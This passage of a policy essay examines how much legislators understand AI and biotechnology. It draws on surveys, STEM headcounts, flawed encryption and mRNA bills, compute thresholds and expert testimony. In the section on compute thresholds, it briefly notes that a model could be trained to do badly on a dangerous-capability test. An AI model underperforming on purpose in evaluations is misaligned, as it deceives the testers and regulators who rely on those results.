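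With more than 1,000 responses, sampling error is only about 3 percentage points either way. The answers are hard to interpret, however, because officials set their own standard of "adequately" and may have been thinking of the technology, the law, the budget or what their residents want. A mayor who has sat through one sales presentation may feel better informed than a colleague who has read several contracts for AI systems and learned enough to feel uneasy. Low confidence therefore does not necessarily indicate low knowledge, and it may even be useful in a legislator if it leads them to consult an expert.

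Many of these officials also had little reason to study AI. When asked whether their local government would have to make decisions about it in the next few years, 57 percent thought it unlikely and 34 percent thought it likely. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023, but Hatz and colleagues saw no sign that the extra attention to AI had made officials feel better prepared. Because CivicPulse surveyed different people in each round, the surveys cannot show whether any individual official's views changed.

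"I don't know" answers may also be a sign of ignorance, but how good a sign depends heavily on the question. When the survey asked how AI would affect inequality in their community between 2025 and 2050, 20 percent of officials said they did not know. An economist might well give the same answer, and Hatz and colleagues accept that some of the uncertainty reflects how hard such forecasts are.

They also warn that their results do not necessarily apply to state or federal policymakers, who write most of the AI bills. Town councillors have no committee staff or research service, so state senators and members of Congress might feel better prepared. The second round took place three and a half years ago, and chatbots have since become an everyday tool in many legislative offices. That may have raised lawmakers' confidence, whether or not it raised their understanding.

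### A survey that 2 percent answered

In December 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators an invitation to an online survey on AI policy, and 129 offices in 44 states took part. They write in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that they asked about prior knowledge of AI, but their question was how much the respondent had heard about AI "before today", from nothing at all to a lot. This measures exposure rather than knowledge, since someone who has seen fifty headlines about AI can truthfully answer "a lot" without being able to say what a model is. The survey was also open to staff, so any given answer may not have come from a legislator.

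Most of the other questions concern opinions, and some require no knowledge of AI. For instance, 96 percent of respondents supported managing AI carefully. The question of whether to start regulating AI now or wait is slightly more relevant to what legislators know. Sixty-five percent preferred to start now. The option to wait included the reason that "we don't know enough about it yet". Legislators who chose it might have been admitting their own ignorance, or might have meant that scientists did not know enough either.

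The response rate makes all these percentages hard to use. With 129 replies, random error alone is about 9 points either way, but a greater concern is that the legislators who replied may differ from those who didn't. Suppose that 30 percent of state legislators had heard a lot about AI, and that 3.5 percent of this group answered the email, compared with 1 percent of everyone else. About 77 replies would then come from the first group and 51 from the rest, so 60 percent of respondents would report having heard a lot. A difference of 2.5 percentage points in response rates, which the researchers could not see, would have doubled the figure. The example is hypothetical, but an email about AI policy is likely to draw more replies from people interested in the subject.

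Jacobson and colleagues call a response rate of about 2 percent typical for this kind of survey. They compared their sample with all state legislators and found it similar in sex (32 percent women, against 31 percent), chamber and years in office, but less so in party (65 percent Republican, against 54 percent). Researchers can correct for party by giving Democrats' answers more weight, but not for interest in AI, because nobody knows how interested the other 7,226 legislators are. No legislators from California or Texas, the two most populous states, took part.

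Higher response rates reduce the risk of nonresponse bias. Ipsos MORI interviewed 38 percent of the MPs it contacted in 2011, and 30 percent of Ohio's legislators answered the 2026 poll on their use of AI. The Jacobson survey is also dated. It ended months before ChatGPT was released, and the question "how much have you heard about AI?" would hardly distinguish one legislator from another today.

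### Counting scientists

Researchers can count legislators' degrees and former jobs without surveying them. Rutgers' Eagleton Institute of Politics keeps a database of state legislators with training in science, engineering or health care. It is the first public database of its kind to cover the whole country, according to the institute's *National inventory of scientists, engineers and health care professionals*. Staff work from published biographies, so they can include every legislator in every state and repeat the count after each election.

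When the database began in 2021, about 3 percent of state legislators met its criteria for STEM expertise. A later count found 316, or about 4 percent, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. The number then appeared to fall by 25 percent in six months. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Declining STEM Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (2025) put it at 309 (4.09 percent) in September 2024 and 231 out of 7,523 (3.07 percent) in March 2025. The lab, which supports the database, called the decline a "warning flag".

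The fall is probably much smaller. The lab's article also gives figures for each profession, and these do not fit the total.

| Background | September 2024 | March 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health professionals | 211 | 193 | −9% |
| Scientists | 74 | 72 | −3% |
| Engineers | 26 | 22 | −15% |
| Sum of the three groups | 311 | 287 | −8% |
| Published total | 309 | 231 | −25% |

A total cannot normally fall by 25 percent when none of its parts has fallen by more than 15 percent. A few legislators may belong to two groups, which would explain the difference of 2 between the sum and the total in 2024, but is unlikely to explain a difference of 56 six months later. The 2025 total seems to leave out nearly all of the 57 "other" health professionals, such as mental health providers, whom the article lists alongside the doctors, nurses, pharmacists and dentists. The article's breakdown by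 sex includes 72 scientists and 22 engineers, as in the table, but only 137 health professionals, 56 fewer than the table's 193. If the omitted professionals are included, the share of legislators with a science background fell only from about 4.1 to 3.8 percent, and their number fell by about two dozen.

Either way, the numbers are small, and those most relevant to AI are smaller still. Two thirds of the 287 are health professionals, and 94 are scientists or engineers, or one state legislator in 80. Six states had none: Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, South Dakota, West Virginia and Wyoming. South Dakota's legislators also have very few staff to ask. Congress, too, has few members from science or technology.

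These counts are a poor measure of how many legislators understand AI. The New Jersey State Policy Lab groups data scientists with biologists, chemists and public health specialists, though only the data scientists are likely to have trained a model. Engineers may have spent their careers designing bridges. Even a computing degree from the 1980s or 1990s predates the methods behind today's chatbots, and a legislator who has not kept up may be confident about things that are no longer true. Counts of British MPs with science degrees have the same problems.

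The fit is somewhat better for biotechnology, because doctors and nurses have at least studied biology. But a doctor who understands gene editing as a treatment may never have thought about how a company screens orders for DNA. General education does not fill the gap. *New literacy challenge for the twenty-first century* (Chapman, Likhanov and colleagues, 2018) reports the test scores of 5,404 people who had gone to school in 78 countries. Scores differed by profession and level of education, but genetic knowledge was poor overall, even among the well educated. The participants were not legislators, but most legislators are well-educated people who never studied genetics, so the result probably holds for many of them.

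A count of degrees also misses people who learned in other ways. The Rutgers database would leave out a lawyer who learned about AI by working on a bill, though she may well understand that bill better than any of the 94 scientists and engineers. The database is more useful for studying whether people with scientific careers behave differently once in office.

### Factual questions about AI and biotechnology

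None of these studies tested legislators' factual knowledge of AI or biotechnology. We therefore can't learn from them what share of the people voting on AI bills could explain what happens to a model in training, or why a screening threshold of 50 nucleotides catches more than one of 200. Lawmakers' technical knowledge is central to the argument about technically literate lawmakers, but it has hardly been measured. Both those who call legislators ignorant of technology and those who reply that legislators have caught up rely mostly on anecdotes such as the 2018 Facebook hearing.

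The questions would not be especially hard to write. A pollster could ask whether a chatbot's model changes as soon as someone pastes a letter into it, or whether a safety test's results still hold after the company retrains the model. For gene synthesis, the question could be whether a buyer can get around a check by splitting an order between suppliers. Each subject would need its own set of questions, and those on AI would need frequent revision. Asking committee staff the same questions would show how far they could fill the gaps in members' knowledge.

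Getting legislators to answer is harder. An interviewer would have to see them in person, as Ipsos MORI did in 2011, to prevent them from looking up the answers or passing the form to an aide. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise from 40 to 52 percent, a pollster would need about 190 of the 650 MPs in each round, nearly twice as many as either British poll reached. Politicians also gain nothing by taking such a test. Even if the pollster withholds names, a poor result for the group easily makes headlines, as MPs' answers to the coin question did.

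## Bills that describe the technology wrongly

Because almost nobody has tested what legislators know, critics tend to judge them by their bills. Bills are public and their factual mistakes are easy to point out, but sponsors seldom write the text themselves, so it is harder to tell who made the mistakes.

Bills describe technology wrongly for at least four reasons. The sponsor may not understand the technology, or may have copied text that already contained errors. A sponsor with a strong political aim may not care whether the technical description is right. Some descriptions were reasonable when they were written, but the technology has since changed. More technical knowledge would help most with ignorance and careless copying, and least with political aims.

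One way to tell these causes apart is to ask whether the sponsor would amend the bill once somebody explained the error. A sponsor who didn't know about it has every reason to fix it, while one who wants the result regardless will leave the text alone or change the words and keep the effect. The test is imperfect, since sponsors also amend bills to win votes and refuse to amend them out of pride. Most bills also die before their sponsors have to decide, so the best evidence is often what the sponsors, or legislators who copy their bills, put in the next version.

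### Encryption keys that the company does not hold

In April 2016 Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, who led the U.S. Senate Intelligence Committee, released a draft encryption bill, the *Compliance with Court Orders Act of 2016*. It would have required a company that received a court order for data to supply the data "in an intelligible format" or give whatever technical help was necessary to make it readable. The duty covered makers of devices and software as well as communication services, whenever their own product had scrambled the data.

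Encryption scrambles data with a key, a long secret number, and anyone with the right key can unscramble it. Many cloud services keep the keys to their customers' files, so they can obey an order to unscramble them. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys that unscramble messages. Each phone generates two mathematically linked numbers, shares one as a public key and keeps the other private. A sender's phone scrambles a message with the recipient's public key, and only the recipient's private key can unscramble it. The company that runs the service passes on the scrambled message but has no key that can unscramble it.

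Guessing the key would take far too long, because even a fairly short modern key of 128 binary digits has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years to try them all, nearly a billion times the age of the universe. Some apps also delete each key after use, a practice known as forward secrecy, so even someone who seizes the phone later cannot unscramble an intercepted copy of an old message.

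A company in this position cannot comply with an order to produce readable data, as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected in Next TV's *Telecom Companies Face Decryption Mandate*. To comply in future, the company would have to redesign its product to keep a copy of the keys or add some other way of reading messages, usually called a back door. The draft stated that officials could not require or prohibit "any specific design", and the sponsors' summary, reproduced in Poplin's *Burr-Feinstein Encryption Legislation Officially Released* (2016), repeated the assurance. But this gives companies little freedom if every design without a back door breaks the law. As Senator Ron Wyden said in The Intercept's *Bill That Would Ban End-to-End Encryption Savaged by Critics* (2016), a company could choose what its back door looked like but would have to build one.

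The draft also required app stores to ensure that the software they distributed could comply. According to Just Security's *Here's What the Burr-Feinstein Anti-Crypto Bill Gets Wrong*, the bill would in effect have outlawed end-to-end encryption, forward secrecy and even HTTPS, which protects ordinary web traffic. Security specialists have argued for decades that nobody can build a back door that only the police can use, because criminals and foreign spies will look for it too.

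The Brennan Center lists the draft among the signs that Congress lacks technical capacity. Some evidence supports this. The sponsors held a staff briefing the day they released the text, and every speaker was a police officer or prosecutor, with no cryptographer to explain what the bill would do. Feinstein also said that people need strong encryption, while proposing that companies always be able to undo it. If she believed that companies could offer both without making their products less secure, she was wrong about the technology. But she may have understood that products would be less secure and accepted this to catch terrorists. The security expert Bruce Schneier left both possibilities open in *Julian Sanchez on the Feinstein-Burr Bill* (2016), where he wrote that whoever wrote the bill "either has no idea how technology works or just doesn't care", and wondered if the draft was an extreme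 opening bid.

The sponsors' later changes point more towards not caring, or at least towards different priorities. They never formally introduced the draft, but by September 2016 their offices were circulating a revision, which Julian Sanchez of the libertarian Cato Institute described in Just Security's *Feinstein-Burr 2.0*. The original covered encryption that a company "owned, controlled, created, or provided", and the revision kept only "controlled". It also asked for "reasonable efforts" instead of all necessary help, and it exempted critical infrastructure. Feinstein's office dismissed the document as brainstorming, according to Heller (2016), in *Burr-Feinstein bill still looks to force companies to break encryption*.

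These changes answered some of the critics' technical objections while keeping the bill's aim, but they also created new problems. The revision still needed a specialist's review. A company does not, in the ordinary sense, control encryption that customers perform with keys made on their own phones, so the narrower wording might have missed most of the cases the police complained about. Telecommunications networks are also a standard example of critical infrastructure, so the exemption might have excluded the companies the bill was about.

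Later proposals are harder to blame on ignorance. In 2020 Tom Cotton, who now sponsors the gene synthesis bill, and two other senators introduced a bill covering almost any device with a gigabyte of storage. Stanford CIS (2020) described it as the back-door mandate nobody had dared to introduce before. The Florida Senate's *CS/SB 868* (2025) told social media companies to provide "a mechanism to decrypt end-to-end encryption" for minors' accounts and others when police had a warrant or subpoena. Its drafters knew the term and knew that the mechanism did not exist. TechRadar's *A win for privacy* (2025) reported that the state Senate passed the bill and the House blocked it.

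Britain has come closest to running the test in full. In January 2025, according to press reports, British officials secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data that users worldwide had stored in iCloud. Apple said it could not decrypt the data. The writer Alexander Cohen, quoted in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (Tsai, 2026), describes the government's reply as, in effect, "then change the system so that you can." Apple stopped offering this encryption to new users in Britain. The government later limited its demand to UK users, and *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple is challenging that version too. Officials who are told that something is impossible and then ask for a redesign have understood the explanation. They disagree about how much security to give up or how much a redesign would cost.

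That disagreement continues in Congress. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) warns in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote* that the annual defence bill may include the STOP CSAM Act. The act targets child sexual abuse material, but the group considers it a threat to encrypted messaging.

### Messenger RNA as a weapon of mass destruction

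A group of state bills on messenger RNA (mRNA) contain much cruder errors. In April 2025 eight Republicans in the Minnesota House introduced *HF 3219* (2025), a bill to classify mRNA products as weapons of mass destruction and make it a crime to possess or supply them. Its definition of these products begins with COVID-19 vaccines, which it describes as "gene altering agents" made by "substituting two N-methyl-pseudouridine amino acids for the usual uridine components".

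This misdescribes what mRNA does in a cell. The cell copies a gene from the DNA in its nucleus into a strand of mRNA, which then leaves the nucleus. A structure called a ribosome reads the strand three letters at a time, adding one amino acid for each group of three. The chain of amino acids folds into a protein, and the cell soon breaks the mRNA down. In an mRNA vaccine against the coronavirus, tiny fat particles carry ready-made mRNA into the cell, where ribosomes use it to make the virus's spike protein. This mRNA does not enter the nucleus or change any gene.

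Uridine is one of the four letters of RNA, and N1-methylpseudouridine is a modified version of it. It is therefore a building block of RNA, which carries the instructions for making a protein, and not an amino acid, which is a building block of the protein itself. The number in the bill is also wrong, because manufacturers replace every uridine in the strand, and there are hundreds. The vaccines' designers did change two amino acids in the spike protein to hold it in a stable shape, so whoever wrote the sentence may have combined two separate facts. The rest of the sentence is partly right, since the modified letter does help the mRNA avoid an immune reaction and lets the cell make more protein from it.

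The bill's author was apparently not a legislator. Ingraham (2025), in *MN Republicans introduce vaccine criminalization bill drafted by Florida hypnotist*, traced the language to Joseph Sansone, who has falsely claimed that mRNA injections killed more Americans than the two world wars and Vietnam combined. *They want to claim vaccines are a bioweapon now* quotes supporters of the bill who credit Sansone with the model legislation behind it. The Autoimmune Institute's *What Minnesota HF 3219 Says—and What the Science Says* reports that a template was circulating in several states in early 2025 and cited no peer-reviewed research.

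The repeated amino acid mistake shows where later texts came from. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1949* and the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2974* (2026), which the sponsors titled the "Sansone mRNA Bioweapons Prohibition Act", both repeat it almost word for word.

| Bill | Changes to the text | Penalty | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota HF 3219, April 2025 | Earliest of the three | Up to 20 years in prison | Referred to the House education policy committee |
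| Tennessee SB 1949, January 2026 | Very few | Same as for a weapon of mass destruction | Referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee; dead by 24 April 2026 |
| Arizona HB 2974, February 2026 | Covers only modified mRNA; adds self-copying mRNA | Up to life in prison if someone dies | Second reading in the House, 10 February 2026 |

None of the three became law. The Minnesota Legislature records no action on its bill after the referral except changes to its sponsors, and the two-year legislature finished its regular business in May 2026. The Minnesota Senate's version, SF 3456, also failed. BillTrack50's *TN SB1949* (2026) gives the end date for Tennessee, and BillTrack50 shows no action in Arizona after the second reading. Heartland Signal's *Minnesota GOP introduces second bill designating mRNA vaccines as weapons* (2025) reported that the penalty under the weapons bills was a $500 fine,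 but that figure seems to belong to a milder proposal, the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 3152* (2025), which would have banned "gene-based vaccines".

A bill's failure is weak evidence that anyone in the legislature noticed its mistakes. CIDRAP's *Over 400 state vaccine bills, 9 new laws, 2 fed charters* reports a New York Times count of more than 400 state vaccine measures in the year to July 2026, of which 209 aimed to weaken vaccination rules or trust in vaccines. Only nine of the measures became law. A few leaders can stop a bill in committee without recording a vote against it, a practice Terrell (2026) complains about in *Why mRNA Bans Keep Dying in Committee*, published in a magazine sympathetic to the bans. They may do so because the bill gets the science wrong, or because it is embarrassing or short of votes.

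The Minnesota text would have applied to far more than COVID-19 vaccines. It covers "all injections or products containing mRNA", except natural mRNA, so it includes the personalised cancer vaccines now in clinical trials. To make one, a laboratory compares a patient's tumour with healthy tissue and identifies mutations found only in the tumour. It then makes mRNA that codes for fragments of the mutated proteins. The patient's cells produce the fragments, and the immune system learns to attack cells that carry them. Ingraham reports that thousands of cancer patients were taking part in trials of such vaccines, and that some research at Minnesota's Mayo Clinic would have become a crime.

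The bill would probably also have banned some gene-editing treatments, because several of them use mRNA to make the editing protein inside the patient's body. In CAR-T therapy, doctors permanently insert a gene into a patient's immune cells so that the cells attack a cancer. The bill may well not have covered this therapy, since it usually relies on a virus to carry the gene. Supporters justified the ban by the danger of altering genes, but it could have outlawed a cancer treatment that does not alter them while allowing CAR-T, which does.

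A biologist could have quickly corrected the amino acid error, but the bill would still have banned the vaccines through its clause on all mRNA products. The Arizona version shows how little the ban depended on the science. State law there already defines a weapon of mass destruction as something designed or intended to cause multiple deaths or serious injuries. The bill adds the vaccines to the list without any argument that they fit this definition. It also adds them to the definitions of "biological agent", "toxin" and "vector", although a vector is what carries an agent or toxin to its victim.

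Arizona's legislators also had access to a correct account of mRNA in a summary that the House majority's research staff prepared in the same session for another bill, the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2334*, on mRNA vaccines in food. Representative Heap, who sponsored that bill, was also a sponsor of the weapons bill. In Minnesota, two sponsors took their names off the bill within a month of its introduction, for reasons the record does not give, but two others added theirs, one of them in March 2026 after nearly a year of public criticism. Borrowing explains how the mistake got into three legislatures, and a political aim best explains why nobody removed it. The sponsors may sincerely believe that the vaccines have killed huge numbers of people. That would also be a factual error, but explanation has so far failed to correct it.

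In Iowa, Senator Doug Campbell first proposed fining people who gave mRNA vaccines, then after objections changed the bill to make manufacturers give up their legal protection from lawsuits, as Axios' *States push fight against mRNA vaccines* reported. The new version had a similar aim but no longer depended on any claim about biology. In Montana, a ban failed after two dozen Republicans voted against it, though one of the lawmakers said she agreed with the premise and had put personal freedom first.

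The best example of a sponsor who knew and used the technical definitions is Idaho Senator Brandon Shippy, who proposed a ten-year halt to "human gene therapy products" for infectious diseases, chiefly mRNA vaccines. Doctors objected in East Idaho News' *Idaho Republican pushes ban of mRNA vaccines against COVID, gene therapy products* that these vaccines are not gene therapy. But Shippy explained in his announcement, KBOI's *Senator Brandon Shippy Introduces S1036, Human Gene Therapy Moratorium*, that the bill followed the federal drug regulator's definition of gene therapy while removing its exemption for vaccines. That definition includes products that work through the "translation" of transferred genetic material, and ribosomes translate mRNA. The label was therefore a deliberate legal choice, though it could mislead people into thinking that the vaccines change a person's genes.

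Shippy's bill also exempted treatments for cancer and genetic disorders, which the Minnesota text did not. After it failed, he returned in 2026 with a version that the Idaho Legislature's *Statement of Purpose RS33526 / S1346* describes as a two-year halt for children and pregnant women only. The Alliance for mRNA Medicines (2026), an industry group, told the committee that the bill still misclassified the vaccines. Its list of Idaho research at risk included a lung cancer trial, even though the bill exempted cancer treatment. The committee sent the bill to be amended on 5 March, but the Idaho Legislature's *S1346* (2026) shows it back in committee on 30 March. The new version applied to fewer people and for less time, but Shippy kept the disputed label because the bill would not have covered the vaccines without it.

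### Counting operations to find dangerous AI

Recent AI laws use a technical measure that many specialists consider crude and that the drafters knew was crude. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, and New York's RAISE Act both set a training-compute threshold, which applies duties to AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

Developers can estimate a model's total from two quantities. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. The other is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The usual estimate is therefore

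operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>,

which is below the line. If the developer trains the same model on 40 trillion tokens, the result is

6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>,

which is above it. The model crosses the line at about 33 trillion tokens, and nothing in particular happens to its abilities at that point.

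Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters belong in the formula. A model advertised as having a trillion parameters may use 50 billion per token. Training it on 40 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well under the threshold. A legislator who put the advertised figure into the formula would get a number twenty times too high.

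The more serious weakness is that operations measure how much computing goes into a model, not how dangerous it is. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take an eighth as many two years later, which would put it below the threshold. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation, and pass on much of the large model's ability with relatively little computing. A model trained only on biological data might help someone design a pathogen even if training it took very little computing.

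Some of the gap opened after the threshold first appeared. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> when developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. From late 2024, companies made rapid gains by training models to reason through problems and letting them compute for longer before answering. Reasoning training adds to the total if the law counts it, but the computing a model does to answer a question is left out because it happens after training.

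The drafters had good reasons to use training computation as the measure anyway. A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will take before it starts, while nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. An auditor can check the amount against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Because so much computing is expensive, the threshold leaves out universities and most small companies without anyone examining their models. A test of dangerous abilities would be closer to what lawmakers care about, but experts disagree on how to design one, and a company might train a model to do badly on it.

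In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He then asked a group of academics for advice. In a June 2025 report, they judged training compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on cost but recommended combining it with other measures. Senator Scott Wiener, a lawyer who had sponsored the vetoed bill, responded to the criticism in SB 53. He kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but added provisions to compensate for its faults. The law counts later training as well as the original run, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and requires a state department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027.

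None of this solves the problem of a cheap, dangerous model from a small company. But it is what one would expect from a drafter who understood the objection and had no better measure. The threshold is meant to pick out the models worth examining, so a critic who calls it illiterate because it does not measure danger has missed its purpose.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Britain's 2015 rules on mitochondrial donation are an example of a technical text written after specialists had settled most of the factual questions. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and have 37 genes, separate from the roughly 20,000 in the nucleus. Children inherit these genes from their mothers, and faults in them can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. Doctors can avoid passing on the faults by moving the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria and no longer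 has its own nuclear DNA. The child then has nuclear DNA from two parents and a tiny amount of mitochondrial DNA from the donor.

In 2008, Parliament gave ministers the power to permit the technique later by regulation. The fertility regulator convened expert panels to review the science in 2011, 2013 and 2014. They found no evidence that the methods were unsafe, but asked for further experiments. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, examined the ethics in 2012, and the government consulted the public on draft regulations in 2014. Writing the final text required an accurate understanding of the biology, because it sets out each permitted procedure in steps and includes an exception for the DNA in polar bodies, the small cells that an egg sheds as it matures.

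On 3 February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 in a free vote, and the House of Lords followed by 280 to 48. Some opponents still doubted that the methods were safe. But much of the debate was about moral questions that no experiment could resolve, such as whether it is acceptable to destroy embryos, as one of the methods does, or to make a change that a girl could pass on to her own children, so members who fully understood the biology could still vote either way. Doctors in Newcastle reported in 2025 that eight babies had been born after the treatment. Some had low levels of the faulty mitochondrial DNA, a possibility the expert panels had considered.

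The text was accurate because of the regulator, the expert panels and the officials who drafted it, and because they had seven years, which AI legislation rarely gets. The members were not unusually good at science, and in 2011 members of the same House of Commons had done poorly on the coin-toss question.

Even this process involved a disputed definition. In 2014 the government adopted a working definition of genetic modification that covered only changes to nuclear DNA, so ministers could say that mitochondrial donation was not genetic modification. Robert Winston, a fertility specialist and member of the House of Lords who supported the treatment, objected that it obviously was. Like Shippy in Idaho, the government had adjusted a scientific term to suit a policy. But the British regulations did not depend on the term, so a member who rejected the government's definition could still read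 the permitted steps and know what the vote would allow.

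## The argument for technically competent lawmakers, premise by premise

The British rules on mitochondrial donation, which owed their accuracy to specialists and officials, are an awkward case for anyone who argues that lawmakers need technical competence of their own. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Good decisions on AI and biotechnology depend on technical facts.
2. Lawmakers cannot get those facts reliably from other people unless they understand something of the subject themselves.
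3. The people who know most about these technologies often stand to gain or lose from the decision.
4. Mistakes are costly, and there is little time to avoid or correct them.
5. Lawmakers who decide on AI and biotechnology should therefore be technically competent.

Advocates rarely set out the whole argument. Ash Carter, a physicist and former US defence secretary, doubted in The Hill's *How Congress Can Step Up on Innovative Technology Issues* (2019) that a Congress unfamiliar with the basics of social media could tackle AI and genome editing. The Brennan Center focuses mainly on slanted advice and expensive mistakes, and Transformer warns that Congress relies on company briefings when it lacks technical literacy. Myers and Coffé, in *Why we need more STEM experts in politics*, want more members of parliament with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

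These writers share much of the reasoning but recommend different things, partly because "lawmakers" in the conclusion can mean every member, a few members, or the legislature together with its staff. The premises support some of these readings much better than others.

### Facts and values

Many votes on technology depend on what people want rather than on what is true. Justice Elena Kagan gave an example in her dissent from the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a ruling on who decides what an unclear statute means. Congress had told two agencies to provide for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in Grand Canyon National Park. Engineers can measure the noise of sightseeing flights, but they can't determine by measurement how much quiet is worth the loss of a flight, which Kagan called a policy trade-off.

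AI and biotechnology raise many questions that technical expertise alone cannot settle. A machine-learning researcher has no special authority on whether adults should be free to form attachments to companion chatbots, and a geneticist cannot settle whether it is wrong to destroy embryos. Carter wanted experts to analyse every option and members of Congress to choose among them.

In practice the two kinds of question are hard to separate, even when a question looks purely technical, as in another of Kagan's examples. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates proteins as "biological products", so it has to decide when a chain of amino acids counts as a protein. It drew the line at chains of more than 40 amino acids in a specific, defined sequence. The drug company Teva sued because the definition excluded its multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone, a mixture of chains with no single sequence.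 Classification as a biological product might have protected the drug from some cheaper copies. A judge sided with the FDA in 2020. A legislator deciding where to draw that line would have needed to understand both the biology and the money at stake.

Somebody must also supply the facts before members can tell which vote fits their values. A member may care more about preventing an attack than about sparing laboratories some delay, and still not know whether to vote for a screening threshold of 50 nucleotides or 200. That depends on how many false alarms each would cause and how easily a buyer could join shorter pieces. The first premise therefore holds for many votes, though not all, if it means that facts are necessary rather than sufficient. It does not follow that the member must know them personally.

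### Relying on colleagues

Legislatures already divide technical work among their members. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained in *Information and Legislative Organization* (1991) why this can benefit everyone. In the model he developed with Thomas Gilligan, the outcome of a law, *x*, is the sum of the policy that the chamber passes, *p*, and an effect that only specialists can estimate, ω:

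*x* = *p* + ω.

Suppose a chamber wants to spend $50 million in total on a DNA screening programme, and the total will be the budget it votes plus an overrun that only the committee can predict. If the committee also wants to spend $50 million, it has no reason to misreport the overrun. If it wants to spend $80 million, it can understate the overrun by $30 million so that the chamber votes a larger budget. Members who know nothing about screening can therefore safely follow a committee whose aims match their own, but should be wary of one that wants to spend more than they do.

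Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins made a similar case for citizens and legislators in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998). They argued that people can make reasonable choices with little information if they take advice from someone who knows the subject and has a reason to be honest. That reason may be shared interests, a penalty for lying, a good chance that someone will check the statement, or a sacrifice the speaker would make only if the matter were important. Legislators have plenty of advice to choose from. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) mention committee reports, party whips, colleagues and calls from White House staff among the signals that reach an undecided legislator.

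This is a serious objection to the second premise. A member who votes on a hundred bills in a session cannot study each of them, and following a well-informed colleague with similar aims is often the best use of the member's time. But this works only if the colleague is well informed. The few members whom the others follow have no such colleague in the chamber, so they have to get the facts from outside specialists, who may contradict each other.

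### Choosing between two experts

In *Experts*, a paper in the philosophy of knowledge, Goldman (2001) describes the "novice/2-expert problem", in which two apparent experts disagree and the listener has no opinions in their field firm enough to judge between them. Many of the statements on each side are what he calls esoteric, meaning the listener cannot tell whether they are true. The philosopher John Hardwig had concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thought that too pessimistic and listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to decide which expert to trust.

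| Evidence | What a legislator could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | See whether one of them answers every objection and the other does not | A practised speaker can seem better informed |
| Agreement from other experts | Find out how many specialists take each side | Some may only be repeating others |
| Other experts' appraisals | Check qualifications and reputation | A whole field can share a bias |
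| Interests | Ask who pays each witness | Both may have something to gain |
| Track record | Compare past predictions with what happened | A new technology offers few past predictions |

Counting how many experts agree is riskier than it looks. Suppose an expert says that an AI model is safe to release. She would say so 80 percent of the time if it were safe and 40 percent of the time if it were not, so her statement is twice as likely if the model is safe. A legislator who started at even odds should move to 2 to 1 in favor of safety, or 67 percent. If a second expert, equally reliable and working independently, agrees, the odds double again to 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

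Now suppose the other expert repeats what the first one says 90 percent of the time, whether or not the model is safe. The ratio is then (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9), which is still 2, so the legislator should stay at 67 percent. The same goes for ten witnesses who all rely on one company's test report. In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes Goldman's general principle and argues that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail if, for example, the followers are good at choosing whom to follow, because their choice would then be evidence about the leader. The calculation above avoids this difficulty by assuming that the legislator already knows how reliable the first expert is, which real legislators seldom know.

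Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, because some claims that only experts can assess today become easy for anyone to check later. Hardly anyone can work out now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. A legislator could likewise compare what an AI company predicted two years ago with what its models can do now. A government tester could place disguised dangerous orders with a gene supplier to check its claim that it catches them all. For the gravest risks, such as an engineered pandemic, waiting to see whose predictions were right would be too dangerous.

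Goldman's paper only partly supports the argument for technically literate lawmakers, because he concludes that novices can sometimes choose well between experts while remaining novices. A legislator doesn't need to know biology to distrust a witness who is paid by one side and has been wrong before. The tests are harder to apply when both experts are qualified and sincere. A member can't tell whether a witness answered an objection without understanding the objection, or whether two safety evaluations are independent without knowing that both could have used the same test questions. A little knowledge of the subject makes each test more useful, and the few members who question the specialists need it most.

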